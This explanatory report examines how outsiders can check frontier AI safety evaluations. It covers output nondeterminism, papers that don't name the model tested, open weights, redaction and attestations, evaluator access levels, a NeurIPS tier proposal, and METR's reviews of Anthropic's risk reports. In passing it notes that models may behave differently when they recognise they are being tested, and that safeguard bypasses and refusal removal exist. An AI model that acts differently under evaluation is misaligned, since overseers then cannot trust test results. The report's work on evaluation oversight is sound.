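A tiny change in token scores usually makes no difference, but it can reverse the order of two tokens whose scores are nearly equal. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may diverge. This is more likely in long answers. If there were a one-in-10,000 chance of a reversal at each token, a ten-token answer would change about 0.1% of the time, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning about 63% of the time. Most tests of reasoning models and agents involve very long outputs.

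One known fix is to use software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes the model slower, and it works only if the hardware and the rest of the software also stay the same. Another is to process requests one at a time, which is more expensive. Someone running a model on their own machines can do either, but an API customer can't make the company do so. Michaelov and colleagues found that the APIs of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer fully deterministic output even where customers could control some sampling settings.

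Customers are now losing some of that control. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and its recent models already accepted only the default value. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. A 2025 script that sets the temperature to zero may therefore fail on a newer model. Ghosh and colleagues treated a missing temperature as a reporting failure, but that makes less sense when the tester could not choose the temperature.

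Testers can still ask each question several times and report the average and the spread. A reliable average is enough for most evaluations, even if individual answers aren't repeatable. If testers also save the full answers, another team can check the grading without generating them again.

### Papers that don't identify the model

None of these precautions help if a paper doesn't identify the model. Gringras and Salahshoor first released *Frontier Lag*, their study of academic papers, in May 2026. In the September revision, only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could check gave the evaluation date (28% in medicine and 5% in coding). Only 1.2% reported every applicable setting on their list, which included reasoning, tools and scaffold.

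Many papers name only "ChatGPT", which has run on several models. Gringras and Salahshoor usually treated this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, an assumption that makes the papers look more outdated than they may be. Anyone repeating one of these studies would have to make a similar guess.

They also used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to measure how far the tested models were behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

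That figure depends heavily on guessed dates. When a paper didn't give an evaluation date, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median was 3.52, but those papers may have been prepared with unusual care, so their gap may not be typical. The gap was positive under every assumption, but its size is uncertain.

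An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts presented their conclusions as about AI in general instead of the models tested. If a 2026 paper tests GPT-4o mini without tools or reasoning and concludes that "AI" can't do a task, readers may wrongly assume that newer models can't do it either. If the task is dangerous, that would falsely reassure them. A result from an old model can still be correct, though, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests on newer models.

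Model reports have less of this problem because they come out with the model and usually name it in the title.

### What open weights restore

Outsiders can check some claims about a model without its weights. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient for an existence proof, which shows that something is possible. If a model finds a working attack on a program, others can test the attack even after the model is no longer available. Claims that a model *can't* do something are much harder to check, because they depend on many failed attempts and on how hard the testers tried. Developers make this kind of claim when they conclude that a model is below a capability threshold.

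Open weights make such claims easier to test. A team can save a fixed copy of the model, run it without the company's filters and hidden prompts, see the probability of every possible next token, and use software that gives repeatable output. It can also fine-tune the model to see whether extra training brings out a dangerous ability. Fine-tuning closed models is becoming harder. From 6 January 2027, even OpenAI's existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform.

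Even when the weights can be downloaded, results can vary with the hardware, software and numerical precision, so a report needs to state all three. Most people can't run the largest open models and have to use a hosting company, which brings back the problem that Gao and colleagues found. Without the training data, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model had already seen the test questions. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, whether or not their weights are public.

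Open weights also have a drawback that matters more for safety evaluations than for most machine-learning research. Anyone who downloads a model can try to train away its refusals, and Bowen and colleagues consider it clearly unsafe to release the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. A developer that finds such abilities therefore has a good reason to keep the weights closed, even though this prevents outsiders from fully repeating the test.

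## How can results be checked when the test cannot be published?

Developers usually withhold part of a safety test because publishing it could help someone misuse a model, help a competitor, or put the questions into later models' training data, which would let those models score well from memory. Each of these reasons applies to only some of the details that a second team would want.

### What does each reason cover?

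| Detail | Could it help an attacker? | Could later models learn the answers? | Could it help a competitor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers about weapons | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Ordinary laboratory or programming questions | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Prompts that get past safeguards | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Scaffold | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Full transcripts of the model's attempts | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
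| Training data and computing power | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Number of questions and runs | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Exact model version | Rarely | No | Rarely |

The items in the last two rows are the hardest to justify withholding. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows how much a tester can publish about a hacking test without helping a hacker. The British institute built a simulated company network for Anthropic's model to attack. Its post doesn't explain how to carry out the attack, but it gives the number of steps (32), the number of attempts (ten), the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt and the average number of steps completed (22). A model's version name can occasionally be sensitive, for example if it reveals an unreleased product, but testers could identify the version by an arbitrary code instead.

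The risk that test questions end up in training data is the easiest to manage. A reviewer can read the questions safely as long as nobody puts them online, and a developer can publish harmless ones once it stops using the test. Commercial secrecy is much harder for outsiders to assess, because only the developer knows how much a detail would help a rival. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information.

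### Redacted examples and attestations

Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question without its dangerous details, which is the simplest substitute for publishing the whole test. But a developer could pick its best question, so it would be better to draw the example at random or let an outsider choose it.

A developer can use an attestation for details it can't safely publish at all. Under STREAM, the developer leaves the detail out of its report, gives it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues identify the criteria where they expect this to be necessary, but they allow it for any detail that a developer reasonably believes it would be against the public interest to publish.

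An attestation could mean that the independent body received the prompts, thought they were good, or used them to rerun the test. Readers need to know which. Attestations can also come from the developer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. That assurance is useful, but it comes from the company whose model METR was testing.

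Readers also need to know whether the missing details affect the conclusion. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato explained that METR had redacted parts of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions. METR's recent agreement with Anthropic gave METR the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

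### How much access do evaluators need?

Outside evaluators can learn more if the developer gives them more access to the model, more information about it and more time. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
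| AL2 | Grey-box: also see the probabilities of possible tokens and fine-tune the model | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of the developer's own tests | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: inspect and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | A release decision that depends on the results |

Black-box access can include a version of the model without safeguards, which may be enough to repeat many of the tests in a model report. But deeper access can make the results more precise. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a tester who can see token probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single request. Token probabilities are less useful for long answers, because a model can express the same idea in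 many ways.

Time is often the tightest limit. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests but not design new ones, build a scaffold or rerun failed tests. More time has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model, and evaluators may test a different version from the one it releases.

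Deeper access also carries security risks. Evaluators could leak a method for bypassing safeguards, work out parts of a model's design from its token probabilities, or carry knowledge from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, and showing them the most sensitive documents only on site. They argue that these measures can probably manage the risks, since other industries use them, but they did not test this.

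### Narrowing a claim that nobody can check

Attestations and access do not help when a developer refuses to show its evidence to anyone. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer should have to make a weaker claim in such cases.

Their rules would apply to NeurIPS papers that make safety claims about highly capable models. A paper would count if its model was trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or if it reported any test of certain dangerous abilities, whatever the result. The second condition stops authors from avoiding the rules by testing a small but dangerous model. A benchmark score would count as a safety claim only if the authors used it to argue that a model was safe enough, below a threshold or ready for release.

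Authors would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it and one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, marking scheme, data or a substitute, and model version | Anything the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Everything to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | A strong claim with stated qualifications |
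| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not that a model is below a threshold or ready for release |

Authors would also have to state which model version they tested, which safeguards were active and how the test differed from real use. Reviewers could challenge their choice of tier.

For the controlled tier, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. In the paper's invented example, a developer claims, based on 2,400 secret prompts, that its model stays below a threshold for help with weapons. The panel finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope" but adds three caveats. The grading model disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, the testers had not used an agent scaffold, and nobody had checked whether the model behaved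 differently because it recognised the test.

An 8% disagreement rate would affect about 192 of the 2,400 answers, enough to put the model on the wrong side of a nearby threshold. A better scaffold could raise its score further. Someone who read only "adequately supported" would be too confident in the result, so the panel should also state how far the score was from the threshold.

### Objections to the three tiers

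Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that the most important tests are too dangerous to release. They reply that only the public tier requires release, and that small groups of experts already review secret material in medical ethics, classified research and the reporting of software flaws. This is a good answer for any test that a developer is willing to show to a panel. For other tests, the proposal leaves the result unchecked and limits what the evaluators can claim.

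A second objection is that AI companies don't need a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of research papers, but developers publish model reports on their own websites, often on the day they release the model. The proposal would not cover those reports unless regulators or companies adopted the same tiers.

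Others worry that strict rules would drive companies away from the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that companies already mix public reports, redactions and private disclosure, so they would mainly have to fit this practice into a standard format. They add that if a company can't meet even the controlled tier, readers learn something about the claim. But readers would learn this only if the company submitted the paper anyway.

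Critics might also say that repeating a test is of little use if models behave differently in the real world. The reply is that authors would have to describe this difference, which makes the uncertainty easier to trace but does not reduce it.

The remaining objection is that a confidential panel could leak secrets or become too close to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose fixed three-year terms, logs of who opened which files, and a rule that members step aside if they have recently worked with the authors or taken their money. Leaks are a concern even for experienced evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses.

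The proposal would start by adding five questions to the NeurIPS checklist, followed by a trial of the panel on at most five papers a year. Earlier conference checklists did little to speed up the sharing of code or data, so the new questions may not achieve much by themselves. The rule that limits claims is more promising because it penalizes secrecy.

### What reviewers found with inside access

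METR's reviews of Anthropic give the best evidence so far of what confidential checking can achieve. METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this argument partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the report.

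METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A later review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

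METR's most useful discovery came from comparing the public and private versions of the August report. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

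METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, so nobody could have found the understatement without seeing the private version.

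### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR published a much larger study on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

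METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. One piece of evidence that it could publish was an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
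| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The index alone would therefore support anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. METR narrowed this range with evidence that readers can't see. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists what METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

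Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) reads METR as implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That is possible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Someone else with the same access might have reached a different figure.

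Anthropic also limited what METR could examine by dropping, partway through, a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and other research. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These disclosures help readers judge METR's independence but don't supply the missing evidence.

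In a letter of 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the full version even to the House of Commons committee that oversees business and technology. White explained that the information could accelerate other developers and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Such heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November study dealt with how Anthropic improves its models, which is probably what a competitor would most like to know.

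### What reviewers found with public evidence alone

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI had only public evidence for assessing Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index, which put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

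The review also cleared up a dispute about whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. There were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint and the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Some published tests had used the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5. An exact version number could have prevented the dispute.

Epoch AI could not settle the claim about finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the increase could have come from more searching rather than a better model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, reported that Mythos Preview had found only one minor flaw that earlier tools had missed. To separate the two explanations, someone would have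 to give an older model the same budget and code to search.

The index also has weaknesses. It mixes tests that count one attempt with tests that count the best of 8, 12 or 16. Epoch AI assumed that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym had descriptions too vague to be fair, but suspected the true share was higher. Ding and Wu's later audit labelled 22% inconsistent. Critics can find and dispute such choices because Epoch AI listed its benchmarks and adjustments, whereas the redacted part of METR's study is closed to them, even though METR probably had much better evidence.

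### Can two testers' scores be compared?

The British and American institutes have tested some of the same models and published a joint report on OpenAI's o1. But there appears to be no published case in which both gave a score for the same version of a model on the same private test. Their agreement on a general conclusion is useful, but it doesn't show whether either could reproduce the other's score.

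In its first post on Mythos Preview, the British institute AISI reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Epoch AI cites another AISI result in which the April version completed it in three of ten attempts. The most likely explanation is that the first test used the early checkpoint, but the post doesn't say which version was tested. The difference could also be due to chance. If the first test also had ten attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 21% of the time.

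More attempts would help with such comparisons. Mythos Preview also completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60%. A second institute could get one success or six in ten attempts without contradicting the first. Both institutes would also need to use the same token limit, because the model was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens.

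### Is confidential review reproduction or only inspection?

Most confidential review does not meet Gundersen's definition of reproduction, which requires independent investigators to repeat the experiment and reach the same conclusion. The panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would spend a total of 40 to 60 hours on each paper, roughly 6 to 12 per member. That is enough to read the prompts and check some of the marking, but rarely enough to rerun a large evaluation.

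METR went further with Anthropic by recalculating results from the company's internal data, which is similar to rerunning an analysis on the original dataset. METR can find a wrong calculation or a misleading summary this way, as it did with the August report, but it would also have to rerun the underlying tests to find a fault in how Anthropic produced the data. AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, which provided new evidence about the model's hacking ability but didn't check any particular score that Anthropic had reported.

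In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that the evidence itself should be open. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants largely agree on how to prepare them. There are no settled methods for studying whether AI systems might escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. This argument is strongest for questions like the one in METR's November study, where experts who see the same data may disagree about what it means. It is weaker for a biology test with an answer key, because a competent reviewer can check the marking in private.

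A developer could have a private test reproduced without publishing it by giving a second team the questions, the marking scheme and the exact version of the model it tested. The second team would run the test, ideally after trying its own prompts, and publish its score beside the developer's, with the number of runs and the margin of error. Publishing the scores would not help an attacker. The two teams should agree beforehand on how large a difference would count as a failure, since luck alone can move the score on a short test by ten points.

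### What do the rules require?

The EU's code comes closest to requiring independent tests. Companies that sign it must use qualified outside evaluators unless the new model is similarly safe to an existing one or they can't find anyone suitable. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model, including random samples of inputs and outputs from its tests, but the public may get only a summary. Evaluators should have "appropriate" access and, for most tests, at least 20 business days. The code doesn't explain what appropriate access means in practice, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

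California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must disclose how far third parties were involved but don't have to involve any. They may redact trade secrets and information that could threaten public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the unredacted text for five years.

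New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such requirement.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, the company announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic believes evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.
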